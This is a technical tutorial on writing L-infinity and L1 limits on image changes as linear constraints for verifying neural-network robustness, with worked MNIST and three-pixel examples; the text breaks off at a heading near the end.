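# Writing L-infinity and L1 limits on image changes as linear constraints in neural-network verification

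## Images, robustness and linear constraints

Researchers in neural-network verification try to prove facts about trained networks. The property they have studied most is robustness, which means that a small change to an input does not change the network's answer. Proving that an image classifier is robust requires an exact definition of "small change". Two common definitions are an L-infinity limit, which caps the change in each pixel, and an L1 limit, which caps the total amount of change across all pixels. Both limits can be written exactly as linear constraints, which are the linear inequalities that most verification software takes as input.

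### Images and classifiers

A classifier receives a grayscale image as a list of numbers. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives each pixel a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Reading the pixels in a fixed order produces a vector of n = 784 values, or a point in 784-dimensional space. The source image, s, is the correctly classified image from which a robustness question considers changes. A candidate image, x, is an altered image that the limits allow, and its pixel values x₁ to xₙ are the unknowns.

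The network turns this vector into one score per class by passing it through layers. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and in most layers then applies an activation function. Much of the verification literature assumes this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

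The slides of *Lecture 9* (2024), from a University of Pennsylvania course on trustworthy machine learning, contain a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two pixels, two hidden nodes and two classes:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- score of class 0 = h₁ + h₂ + 0.5
- score of class 1 = 2h₁ − h₂ − 1

For the image (0.15, 0.25), the first hidden node has the value 0.4. The second has the value 0, because 0.15 − 0.25 is negative. The scores are then 0.9 and −0.2, so the network answers class 0. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, here 1.1. A digit classifier has nine rival classes for each image, and so nine margins.

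### Local robustness and its negation

A network is locally robust at an image s if it gives every image in a chosen region around s the same label as s. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines this region by distance, requiring x to have the same label as s whenever ‖x − s‖ is at most some radius. The definition has hardly changed since, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) states it in the same form.

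A proof of local robustness covers one image and its surroundings, and as Katz and colleagues point out, it does not necessarily extend to unchecked images. Someone also has to choose the radius, and a sensible value for an image deep inside its class may be far too large for one near the border with another class. Katz and colleagues also considered a global version, which compares every pair of nearby inputs. Checking this needs two copies of the network in a single query, and in 2017 their solver, Reluplex, could manage it only for networks of a few dozen nodes, compared with several hundred for the local version.

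Even a small region contains infinitely many candidates, so testing them one at a time cannot prove robustness. A verifier instead negates the robustness statement and searches for a counterexample, an x that meets three groups of conditions: it lies in the region, its scores follow from the network's arithmetic, and its margin against some rival is zero or less. Any x that meets them all is an image the network gets wrong, and if there is none, the network is robust around s.

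With ten digits, Katz and colleagues write the last condition as an "or" over the nine other digits. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) adds layers to the network so that a single output represents the whole property, then searches the region for that output's minimum. The property holds by that margin if the minimum is positive, and if it is negative, the image that attains it is a counterexample.

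The annual competition for verification tools also uses the negated form, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each specification file describes a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that none exists and the property holds. Newcomers easily misread such a file as describing the property to be proved.

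Definitions of robustness differ on ties. Katz and colleagues assign a label only when its score is strictly higher than all the others, so a margin of zero breaks robustness. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, require only that the margin not be negative. The condition "zero or less" above follows the strict definition, which is more cautious.

A verifier can end in one of three ways, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run. Two terms describe how much these outcomes are worth:

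- A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property.
- A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every property.

Neither soundness nor completeness is very useful alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Szász and colleagues define completeness slightly differently, as certifying every property that is true, and under that definition a program that certifies everything is complete. If a sound verifier meets their definition, any property it does not certify must be false, so for sound verifiers their definition is equivalent to the one in the list.

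The competition's scoring suggests that the field considers a wrong result worse than an inconclusive one. Ladner and colleagues report 10 points for a correct result, none for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong result, so one wrong result cancels fifteen correct ones. When two tools contradict each other, the one that reports a violation has to produce its counterexample, which the organisers can check by running the network once. All of this concerns the network as a function on exact real numbers. Szász and colleagues show that a proof about that function can fail for the same network running in floating-point arithmetic.

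### Three ways to measure a change

The radius in the definition has no meaning until somebody chooses a norm, that is, a rule that assigns a single size to the whole vector of changes x − s. Three norms dominate the literature:

- L-infinity: the largest of the absolute changes |xᵢ − sᵢ|
- L1: the sum of the absolute changes, |x₁ − s₁| + … + |xₙ − sₙ|
- L2: the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance

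The ball of a norm is the set of all points within a given distance of the centre. For a two-pixel image s = (0.5, 0.5) and radius 0.2, the L-infinity ball centred at s is a square in which both pixels run from 0.3 to 0.7. The L1 ball is a diamond with corners at (0.7, 0.5), (0.3, 0.5), (0.5, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.3). The L2 ball is a disc.

The diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square, and all three touch at the four points where one pixel has changed by the full 0.2 and the other has not changed. They differ most when both pixels change. The candidate (0.7, 0.7) lies in the square, but its changes add up to 0.4 and its straight-line distance is about 0.28, so it falls outside the other two. The candidate (0.64, 0.64) is just inside the disc and well outside the diamond. Because a radius of 0.2 is a different requirement under each norm, it helps to use separate letters, with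 ε for the L-infinity limit on each pixel's change and δ for the L1 limit on the total change. Papers are not consistent about this. Katz and colleagues, for example, use δ for the radius under any norm.

According to *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), most work on local robustness uses L-infinity regions, which can be fully described by a list of intervals, while several verifiers handle L2 or L1 balls. L-infinity is surely popular partly because it is convenient. Each pixel has its own lower and upper bound, independent of the other pixels, so the region is a box, and boxes are easy to compute with.

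### Linear constraints and polytopes

A linear constraint compares a weighted sum of the unknowns with a constant, as in x + 3y + z ≤ 10. Products of unknowns, squares and absolute values have no place in it, though an absolute value is sometimes easy to remove: Albarghouthi rewrites |x| ≤ 5 as the pair x ≤ 5 and −x ≤ 5. For two unknowns, a linear inequality keeps everything on one side of a straight line. Several of them together keep the overlap. The lecture slides *Convex sets* call the overlap of finitely many such half-spaces a polyhedron, and a bounded polyhedron a polytope. (Usage varies: Davenport and Romberg, in *ECE 6270 Notes*, use "polyhedron" for the bounded case.)

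The square is a polytope with four constraints: x₁ ≥ 0.3, x₁ ≤ 0.7, x₂ ≥ 0.3 and x₂ ≤ 0.7. An image with n pixels needs 2n of them, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit. The diamond has four sides as well, one for each choice of signs in

±(x₁ − 0.5) ± (x₂ − 0.5) ≤ 0.2.

Whatever the signs of the two changes, one of these four lines adds up their absolute values, and if that line holds, so do the other three. The same argument works for n pixels, so the L1 ball is also a polytope, but describing it this way takes 2ⁿ constraints, one for each choice of signs. For 784 pixels that is about 10²³⁶ constraints, more than any computer could store. Adding one unknown per pixel avoids this problem.

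Finitely many linear constraints cannot describe the disc exactly. If they could, every point on its edge would lie on one of finitely many straight lines. The circle has infinitely many points, so at least one line would contain infinitely many of them, but a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. The same is true of the L2 ball with more pixels, because a flat slice through its centre along two pixel axes is a disc, and a flat slice of a polytope is a polytope. Adding unknowns doesn't help, because discarding them projects a polytope onto the original pixels, and that projection is also a polytope.

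The disc of radius 0.2 can be approximated by a regular octagon that just encloses it, with corners about 0.216 from the centre. A proof of robustness over the octagon also holds for the disc, but a counterexample found near a corner may lie outside the disc, in which case it doesn't show whether the network is robust within the disc.

Complete verification relies on solvers that work with linear constraints. Linear programming (LP) finds the lowest or highest value of a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) also restricts some unknowns to whole numbers. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) describes a common method that drops the whole-number requirement, solves the resulting LP, and splits the problem in two wherever an unknown that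 must be whole comes out fractional. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers accept constraints combined with "and", "or" and "not". They pick a combination of constraints that would make the formula true, and a second procedure checks whether the chosen inequalities can hold together.

Albarghouthi describes how much harder the problem becomes when constraints are not linear. Deciding a logical formula over linear inequalities is NP-complete, but existing algorithms can handle large instances. If the formula may contain polynomial inequalities, the best known algorithms take doubly exponential time in the worst case. An L2 ball is easier than that worst case because its single quadratic constraint is convex, and some optimisation software accepts such constraints. Only tools restricted to linear constraints cannot handle an L2 ball.

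### A linear region does not make a linear problem

Katz and colleagues write that L1 and L-infinity distances suit their solver. This refers to the input region, which linear constraints can describe under either distance. The verification problem as a whole is still nonlinear because the network is nonlinear.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear: its input space splits into polyhedra, and on each one the network computes a weighted sum plus a constant. The two-pixel network above shows this well. Pixel values are never negative, so h₁ is always x₁ + x₂, and only the second ReLU can switch. The margin of class 0 is

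- 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ where x₁ ≤ x₂
- 1.5 + x₁ − 3x₂ where x₁ ≥ x₂

In the slides' example, the network is robust if class 0 wins for all x₁ from 0 to 0.3 and all x₂ from 0.1 to 0.4, which is the L-infinity ball of radius 0.15 around (0.15, 0.25). Solving one LP on each piece gives the lowest margin, which is 0.8 on the first piece, at (0.3, 0.4), and 0.9 on the second, at (0.3, 0.3). Both are positive, so the network is robust on the whole ball.

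One undecided ReLU required two LPs, so k undecided ReLUs require up to 2ᵏ. Bunel and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the ReLUs, which make the problem NP-hard when an LP would otherwise be enough. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied have 300 ReLUs each, so the worst case is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ LPs. Real runs need far fewer, because many ReLUs stay on one side of zero within a small region and don't add cases to check.

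How many remain is hard to predict, but an experiment by Katz and colleagues gives some idea of the spread. They checked whether one of these networks' scores could move by more than a set tolerance when the input moved by at most 0.018. At one input point, the solver took 5 seconds to find a violation with a tolerance of 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.03 and the same input region, it took 38,161 seconds, more than ten hours, to prove that no violation exists.

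Whether the limits on an image are linear does not depend on whether the network is. A box around an image is defined by linear constraints even if the network uses the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation that no finite set of linear pieces reproduces. Albarghouthi encloses that curve in rectangles, which keeps proofs valid but can produce counterexamples that the real network does not have. An L2 ball does not fit into a linear program (LP), even if the classifier is purely linear.

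### A three-pixel classifier

A classifier with no ReLU at all makes it possible to study the region on its own. Take three pixels, the source image s = (0.9, 0.5, 0), and a single rival class with margin

m(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃ − 0.6.

At the source image the margin is 2.7 − 0.5 − 0 − 0.6 = 1.6, so the label is correct. Given the weights, darkening the first pixel by 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.3, brightening the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1, and brightening the third by 0.1 lowers it by 0.2. The third pixel is at the bottom of its range, so it can only get brighter.

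The candidate (0.4, 0.8, 0.1) has margin 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the network misclassifies it. Its pixels have changed by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. It is a counterexample to L-infinity robustness if the per-pixel limit ε is at least 0.5, to L1 robustness if the total budget δ is at least 0.9, and to L2 robustness if the radius is at least about 0.59.

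## A digit one with a limit on each pixel

A limit on each pixel takes the same form for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, as for an image with three. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) checked whether changing each pixel of an MNIST image of a handwritten 1 by at most ε = 0.2 could change its label. *Lab3*, a Northeastern University course exercise, describes this kind of failure, in which a minor change to an image turns a "1" into a "9".

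Leofante and colleagues call such a property an invariance, meaning that if the input meets a precondition, the output meets a postcondition. For the digit 1, the precondition is that x stays within the limit around s, and the postcondition is that class 1 scores higher than each of the other nine classes.

MNIST pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) scales them to run from 0 to 1, as most work does. In this example, each pixel in an image of a 1 can change by at most ε = 0.1. Three of its pixels have the illustrative values 0 (background), 0.5 (grey, at the edge of the stroke) and 0.98 (in the middle of the stroke).

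### From a maximum to 1,568 inequalities

The L-infinity limit is a single condition on the whole image:

max |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε, where the maximum runs over all 784 pixels.

This contains a maximum and 784 absolute values, and a linear constraint allows neither. Two steps remove them.

The largest pixel change is at most ε exactly when every pixel change is at most ε. The single condition therefore becomes 784 conditions of the form |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε, one for each pixel.

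The absolute value |t| is itself a maximum, the larger of t and −t. By the same argument, |t| ≤ ε holds exactly when t ≤ ε and −t ≤ ε, which is the same as −ε ≤ t ≤ ε. Putting xᵢ − sᵢ in place of t gives

−ε ≤ xᵢ − sᵢ ≤ ε for every i.

Both steps are reversible, so the new conditions allow exactly the same images as the old one. Since sᵢ and ε are known numbers, each pixel has a lower bound of sᵢ − ε and an upper bound of sᵢ + ε. This gives 1,568 inequalities in 784 unknowns, with no added variables. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes the L-infinity ball with the same inequalities.

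The argument works only for an upper limit. If a property required some pixel to change by at least ε, the condition |t| ≥ ε would mean "t ≥ ε or t ≤ −ε", and linear constraints alone cannot express this "or".

Some tools treat the change to the image, rather than the changed image, as the unknown. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing properties of networks, defines a perturbation whose entries all lie between −ε and ε and subtracts it from the source image. Subtracting the perturbation allows the same images as adding it, because the interval is symmetric around zero.

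The limit can also differ between pixels. In *Lab3*, the first MNIST exercise changes one pixel and fixes the other 783 by setting each one's lower bound equal to its upper bound. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers (2017) holds the pixels near the border of a digit constant and lets the rest vary. The proof above covers both cases if each pixel has its own limit εᵢ, with εᵢ = 0 for the fixed pixels.

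### Adding the pixel range

With ε = 0.1, the inequalities let the background pixel go down to −0.1, which is darker than black. A candidate image must also satisfy 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1. A number is at least 0 and at least sᵢ − ε exactly when it is at least the larger of the two, and the upper bounds combine in the same way:

max(0, sᵢ − ε) ≤ xᵢ ≤ min(1, sᵢ + ε).

The maximum and minimum in this line involve only known numbers, so the verifier computes them before the solver starts. Each pixel still has two inequalities, and its interval always contains sᵢ.

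| Pixel | Source value | Limit alone | Limit and pixel range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background | 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Edge of the stroke | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Middle of the stroke | 0.98 | 0.88 to 1.08 | 0.88 to 1 |

This step is usually called clipping. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) gives the same formula for MNIST, then rewrites each interval as a midpoint and a half-width. The stroke pixel becomes 0.94 ± 0.06 and the background pixel 0.05 ± 0.05. The source image is therefore no longer at the centre of the box, and the half-width varies between pixels.

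Some worked examples don't clip the bounds to the valid pixel range. *Lab3*, *Knowing When to Stop* (2019) and CORA's *Example*, which verifies MNIST images with a MATLAB toolbox, all set the bounds at the source value plus and minus the limit. Proofs over this larger box remain valid because it contains every allowed image, but the solver may return a counterexample with pixel values that no image can have.

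### The three-pixel classifier at ε = 0.2

The three-pixel classifier has the source image (0.9, 0.5, 0) and the margin m(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃ − 0.6. With ε = 0.2, the clipped box is

- 0.7 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1
- 0.3 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.7
- 0 ≤ x₃ ≤ 0.2

Each pixel can take its worst value separately, so the margin is lowest when the first pixel is at its minimum and the other two are at their maximum. The margin at that point, (0.7, 0.7, 0.2), is 2.1 − 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.4. It is positive, so the classifier is robust at ε = 0.2.

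The verifier's query adds m(x) ≤ 0 to the six bounds. A weighted sum of three of the bounds proves that the query has no solution. The box gives 3x₁ ≥ 2.1, −x₂ ≥ −0.7 and −2x₃ ≥ −0.4. Their sum is 3x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃ ≥ 1, so the margin is at least 0.4, which contradicts m(x) ≤ 0. By Farkas' lemma, every set of linear inequalities without a solution has a weighted sum that gives a contradiction like this one. An LP solver can therefore support an "unsatisfiable" answer with a list of weights, which anyone can check by multiplying and adding the inequalities.

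Clipping made no difference here because the worst candidate was already a valid image. It matters if the sign of the third weight changes, so that the margin is 3x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.6. The source image still has a margin of 1.6 because its third pixel is 0. With ε = 0.3 and no pixel range, the solver can return (0.6, 0.8, −0.3), which has a margin of −0.2 but is not a valid image because its third pixel is negative. With the pixel range, the worst candidate is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has a margin of 0.4, so the classifier is robust.

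### The network in the middle

Between the pixels and the scores of a digit classifier there are ReLUs, and the query has to describe them too. Tjeng and colleagues do this with one added unknown, a, that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output h, and the verifier has already shown that z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The constraints are

- h ≥ z and h ≥ 0
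- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. Since h ≥ 0, z cannot be negative. If a = 0, the second line gives h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and since h ≥ z, z cannot be positive. The last constraint then has no effect, because z is never below l. So the four inequalities and the whole-number requirement reproduce the ReLU exactly. If the pixel bounds are tight enough to show that z never changes sign, a is unnecessary and the ReLU becomes an ordinary linear equation.

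Many classifiers also end with softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Albarghouthi defines it as the exponential of each score divided by the sum of all the exponentials. No finite set of linear constraints describes softmax exactly, but a verifier doesn't need to encode it to check for a change of label. Taking exponentials and dividing them all by the same positive number both preserve the order of the scores, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability. In *Lab3*, the network applies softmax during training, but students pass only the layers before it to the verifier.

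### Nine rivals

Call the scores y₀ to y₉. The digit remains a 1 if y₁ > yⱼ for all nine other digits j. The negation is that at least one of these inequalities fails:

y₀ ≥ y₁, or y₂ ≥ y₁, or y₃ ≥ y₁, and so on up to y₉ ≥ y₁.

Each part is linear in the scores, but the "or" joining them is not. The simplest solution is to run nine queries, one for each rival digit j. Every query contains the same network and the same 1,568 pixel inequalities, plus the inequality y₁ − yⱼ ≤ 0. The source image is robust if all nine queries are unsatisfiable.

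Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* explains that one property has to be split into many queries because the formats that verifiers accept often have no "or". In Vehicle's MNIST tutorial, the progress report for each image reads "9/9 queries complete". The tutorial checks two images with ε = 0.005, and both pass.

The query for a single rival can be written in two ways that differ slightly in meaning. Ehlers started from an image of a 3 and asked whether some image within the limit would be "categorized as a 4", which requires 4 to score higher than every other digit. The inequality y₄ ≥ y₃ only requires 4 to score at least as high as 3, so it might hold for an image that the network labels 5. Checking all nine rivals gives the same verdict either way, because any digit that outscores the correct one satisfies its own inequality.

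With a limit of 0.08 per pixel, Ehlers's tool Planet took 1 minute 46.8 seconds to show that no allowed change makes the network classify the 3 as a 4. With a limit of 0.12, it had no answer after four hours. The 0.08 result doesn't show that the 3 is robust, since an allowed change could still make the network classify it as one of the other eight digits.

A MILP solver can also handle the whole "or" in one query. Tjeng and colleagues encode a maximum with one added unknown for its value and a 0/1 unknown for each number that might be the maximum. Exactly one of the 0/1 unknowns must equal 1. In the digit-one example, the maximum is the highest of the nine rival scores, and the solver checks whether it can reach y₁.

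Before solving, the method removes rival digits that can never score highest. Suppose that within the box the score of 7 lies between 2 and 6 and the score of 0 between −4 and 1.5. Then 0 always scores below 7 and can be left out. If 0 beats 1 on some image, 7 also beats 1 on that image, so leaving out 0 doesn't miss any misclassified images.

Some verifiers, such as the one in *Lab3*, can only check whether each score stays within an interval. Students therefore have to choose intervals in which the lowest value for the correct class is above the highest value for every other class. This is enough to prove robustness, but it is stricter than necessary. Suppose y₁ ranges from 2 to 5 across the box, and y₇ is always exactly one less. The intervals 2 to 5 and 1 to 4 overlap, even though y₇ is always below y₁. CORA's example subtracts the correct class's score from all ten scores and checks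 that the other nine results are negative. Here y₇ − y₁ is always −1, so the check succeeds for this pair, provided that the tool bounds the difference directly instead of computing it from the two separate intervals.

### What the answers mean

If all nine queries for the 1 are unsatisfiable, the network gives the label 1 to every image in the box. Testing could not give the same guarantee, even if there were time to check all 2⁷⁸⁴ corners of the box, because the network can fail between corners. For example, a classifier with one pixel could have the margin |x − 0.5| − 0.01, which two ReLUs can produce. For a source value of 0.45 and ε = 0.1, the pixel runs from 0.35 to 0.55. The margin is 0.04 at the source, 0.14 at the lower end and 0.04 at the upper end, so all three tests pass, but the classifier gives the wrong label at 0.5, where the margin is −0.01.

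A "satisfiable" answer includes values for all the unknowns, including the 784 pixels, so it gives an actual image. The solver stops at the first solution it finds, which may not be the nearest counterexample or a typical one. One satisfiable query shows that the network is not robust, so there is no need to finish the other eight.

Geng and colleagues checked an image of a 1 with ε = 0.2 and a ten-minute limit. The verifier Marabou found counterexamples for three of the nine other digits, and the remaining six queries timed out. The counterexamples are enough to show that the network is not robust around this image at ε = 0.2. In one published counterexample, the network labels the image 8. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) uses the same example and stresses that the verification engine is not at fault. A faster verifier might settle the remaining six queries, but it could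 not prove the network robust around this image at the same ε.

The counterexample also lies in every larger box around the same source image, so the network fails at any ε above 0.2 too. The counterexample doesn't settle whether the network fails at smaller limits. A proof that a box contains no counterexamples also holds for any region inside that box.

Another of Geng and colleagues' experiments includes two more images of a 1. They set ε = 0.05 and required certain ReLUs to be on or off, following a pattern common to the training images of a 1. Inside this smaller region, Marabou found a counterexample for the first image with only one rival, 8, and proved the other eight queries unsatisfiable. For the second image, it found counterexamples with 2, 7, 8 and 9. All of these are also counterexamples for the full box with ε = 0.05, but the proofs for the remaining rivals cover only the part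 of the box where the added condition holds.

Other networks do much better. Tjeng and colleagues checked one MNIST classifier with ε = 0.1. They found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the rest within the time limit.

### All 784 pixels at once

The box bounds each pixel independently, so all pixels can change by their full limit at once, as they do in the worst candidate for the three-pixel classifier. With ε = 0.1, every pixel in the image of the 1 can change by 0.1 in at least one direction even after clipping, because the background pixels can get brighter and the brightest stroke pixels can get darker. The sizes of these changes can therefore add up to 78.4.

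One image at that extreme has the whole background at 0.1 and the middle of the stroke at 0.88. Another candidate changes only one background pixel, to 0.1. Both are at an L-infinity distance of 0.1 from the source, although few people would call the two changes equally small.

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the network's output. Suppose the margin of a linear classifier changes by 0.02 when any one pixel goes from black to white. Changing one pixel by 0.1 then lowers the margin by at most 0.002, while changing all 784 by 0.1, each in the direction that lowers the margin, can lower it by 1.568.

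## The same digit with a limit on the sum of changes

An L1 limit stops many small changes from adding up, because it caps their sum. Take the linear classifier whose margin moves by 0.02 when one pixel goes from black to white. With a total budget of δ = 5, no candidate can lower that margin by more than 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, however it spreads the changes over the image. For the digit 1, a candidate image has to satisfy

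|x₁ − s₁| + |x₂ − s₂| + … + |x₇₈₄ − s₇₈₄| ≤ δ

as well as the pixel range.

Unlike the L-infinity limit, the limit on the sum can't be split into one condition per pixel, because how much one pixel may change depends on how much the others have changed. Leaving out the absolute values gives a linear constraint, Σ(xᵢ − sᵢ) ≤ δ, but it doesn't limit the total change, because darkened pixels cancel brightened ones. For example, shifting the stroke of the 1 a few columns to the right brightens about as many pixels as it darkens, so this sum stays close to zero even though the image has changed a great deal.

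### One inequality for each pattern of signs

lp_solve's *Absolute values*, a manual page for an open-source LP solver, replaces |X| + Y ≤ maximum with the pair X + Y ≤ maximum and −X + Y ≤ maximum. Doing this to the first pixel of the digit turns one inequality into two, each with 783 absolute values left. Doing it to the second pixel gives four, and after the last pixel there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, all of the form

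±(x₁ − s₁) ± (x₂ − s₂) ± … ± (x₇₈₄ − s₇₈₄) ≤ δ.

These inequalities are the 784-pixel version of the diamond's four sides. If the pixel range is ignored, none of them is redundant, because each excludes images that all the others allow. If every pixel changes by the same amount t, slightly more than δ/784, in the directions given by one pattern of signs, the inequality for that pattern fails because its left side is 784t. Any other pattern differs in at least one sign, so its left side is at most 782t, which is still below δ.

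The pixel range shortens the list. A black pixel can only get brighter, so its absolute change is xᵢ, and a white pixel's is 1 − xᵢ. Only grey pixels need both signs. If 700 of the 784 pixels are pure black and the other 84 are grey, the list has about 2 × 10²⁵ inequalities, which is still far too many to use. If every pixel is pure black or pure white, a single inequality describes the limit.

A solver can also start with none of these inequalities, find the candidate with the lowest margin, and check its total change. If the total exceeds the limit, the candidate violates the inequality that has a plus for every pixel that got brighter and a minus for every pixel that got darker. The solver adds that inequality and tries again. This may take two rounds or a great many.

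### One added unknown per pixel

The usual encoding avoids the list by giving each pixel a deviation variable dᵢ, an unknown that has to be at least as large as the pixel's change:

- dᵢ ≥ xᵢ − sᵢ for every i
- dᵢ ≥ sᵢ − xᵢ for every i
- d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇₈₄ ≤ δ

This adds 784 variables and needs 784 + 784 + 1 = 1,569 inequalities. *Extended formulations and the DCP ruleset*, part of the documentation for the convex optimisation package Convex.jl, calls a problem rewritten with added variables like these an "extended formulation".

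The constraints never say that dᵢ equals the change. They only say that it is no smaller, so a solver can return a dᵢ that is too large. The encoding is exact all the same, and the proof has two halves:

- Suppose x and some values of d satisfy all three lines. The first two give |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ dᵢ for every pixel. Adding these up, the total change is at most Σdᵢ, which is at most δ. So no forbidden image gets in.
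- Suppose the total change of x is at most δ. Setting each dᵢ to exactly |xᵢ − sᵢ| satisfies all three lines. So no permitted image is lost.

In the three-pixel classifier, with source image (0.9, 0.5, 0), the candidate (0.8, 0.5, 0) has a total change of 0.1. With δ = 0.5, the deviation variables d can be (0.1, 0, 0), but (0.3, 0.1, 0.1) is equally valid, even though it sums to 0.5 for the same image. Because d can overstate the change, a returned image's distance from the source should be calculated from x rather than from the solver's values of d.

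Bhatia's *Tips and tricks*, a tutorial for the optimisation modelling language JuMP, gives the same pair of inequalities with a warning that they work only when the solver minimises the added variable "down" into the absolute value. This use is an exception to the warning as worded. A verifier minimises the margin, and nothing in the margin pushes dᵢ down, but the proof does not require dᵢ to equal the change. An upper limit on Σdᵢ is enough, because overstating a change can only leave less of the limit for other changes.

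### Rise and fall as separate unknowns

The other compact form splits each pixel's change into a rise pᵢ and a fall qᵢ:

- xᵢ = sᵢ + pᵢ − qᵢ for every i
- pᵢ ≥ 0 and qᵢ ≥ 0 for every i
- Σ(pᵢ + qᵢ) ≤ δ

Suppose the pixel in the middle of the stroke drops from 0.98 to 0.78. The natural description is a fall of 0.2 and no rise, but a solver may instead return a fall of 0.3 and a rise of 0.1, which gives the same pixel value and uses 0.4 of the budget. This can't let in an image that exceeds the limit. Since pᵢ and qᵢ are not negative, |pᵢ − qᵢ| is at most pᵢ + qᵢ, so the true change never exceeds the amount counted. The constraints also don't exclude any permitted image, because each one can be described by pᵢ = max(0, xᵢ − sᵢ) and qᵢ = max(0, sᵢ − xᵢ), the values a pair of ReLUs would compute. At most one of these is positive, so their sum is |xᵢ − sᵢ|.

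The split and the deviation variables describe the same set in different coordinates. Put dᵢ = pᵢ + qᵢ, and solve for the two parts:

pᵢ = (dᵢ + xᵢ − sᵢ)/2 and qᵢ = (dᵢ − xᵢ + sᵢ)/2.

The condition pᵢ ≥ 0 is then the inequality dᵢ ≥ sᵢ − xᵢ, and qᵢ ≥ 0 is dᵢ ≥ xᵢ − sᵢ.

Without counting the pixel range, the sizes for an MNIST digit are as follows.

| Form | Added unknowns | Constraints |
| --- | --- | --- |
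| Sign patterns | none | about 10²³⁶ inequalities |
| Deviation variables | 784 | 1,569 inequalities |
| Rise and fall | 1,568, each at least 0 | 784 equations and 1 inequality |

Bounds on the rise and fall can also replace the separate limits on the pixel value. The bounds pᵢ ≤ 1 − sᵢ and qᵢ ≤ sᵢ keep xᵢ between 0 and 1. They exclude no permitted image, because every such image can be described with at most one of pᵢ and qᵢ positive at each pixel, and that description satisfies the bounds. For a background pixel, where sᵢ = 0, the second bound forces qᵢ = 0, so the modeller can drop that unknown. The choice between the two compact forms is mostly a matter of convenience.

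### The three-pixel classifier with a budget

The margin of the three-pixel classifier, m(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃ − 0.6, is 1.6 at the source image and most sensitive to the first pixel. The worst candidate therefore uses the entire allowed change δ to darken that pixel, unless the pixel reaches black first. With δ = 0.5, the worst candidate is (0.4, 0.5, 0), with margin 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1, so the classifier is robust. With δ = 0.6, it is (0.3, 0.5, 0), with margin 1.6 − 1.8 = −0.2, which is a counterexample.

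As with the box, a weighted sum of constraints proves the result for δ = 0.5. The deviation inequalities imply that the margin is at least 1.6 − 3d₁ − d₂ − 2d₃. Adding the two inequalities for one pixel gives 2dᵢ ≥ 0, so each dᵢ is nonnegative, and replacing all three weights by 3 cannot increase the bound. The margin is therefore at least 1.6 − 3(d₁ + d₂ + d₃), which is at least 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1 because the deviations sum to at most 0.5.

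The list of sign patterns gives the same answer, and here a solver that adds inequalities when it needs them uses only two of the eight. With δ = 0.5 it goes through three candidates:

1. With only the pixel range, the lowest margin is −3.6, at (0, 1, 1). The total change is 2.4, so the solver adds −(x₁ − 0.9) + (x₂ − 0.5) + x₃ ≤ 0.5.
2. The new lowest margin is −0.8, at (0, 0, 0.1). Darkening the second pixel has cancelled part of the other changes, and the true total is 1.5. The solver adds the same inequality with a minus in front of (x₂ − 0.5).
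3. The lowest margin is now 0.1, at (0.4, 0.5, 0). The total change is 0.5, so the candidate is permitted and the search is over.

In the box with ε = 0.2, the worst candidate was (0.7, 0.7, 0.2). Its changes also add up to 0.6, but its margin was 0.4. The same total change lowers the margin more when it can all go into the most sensitive pixel.

### A 4 that becomes a 9

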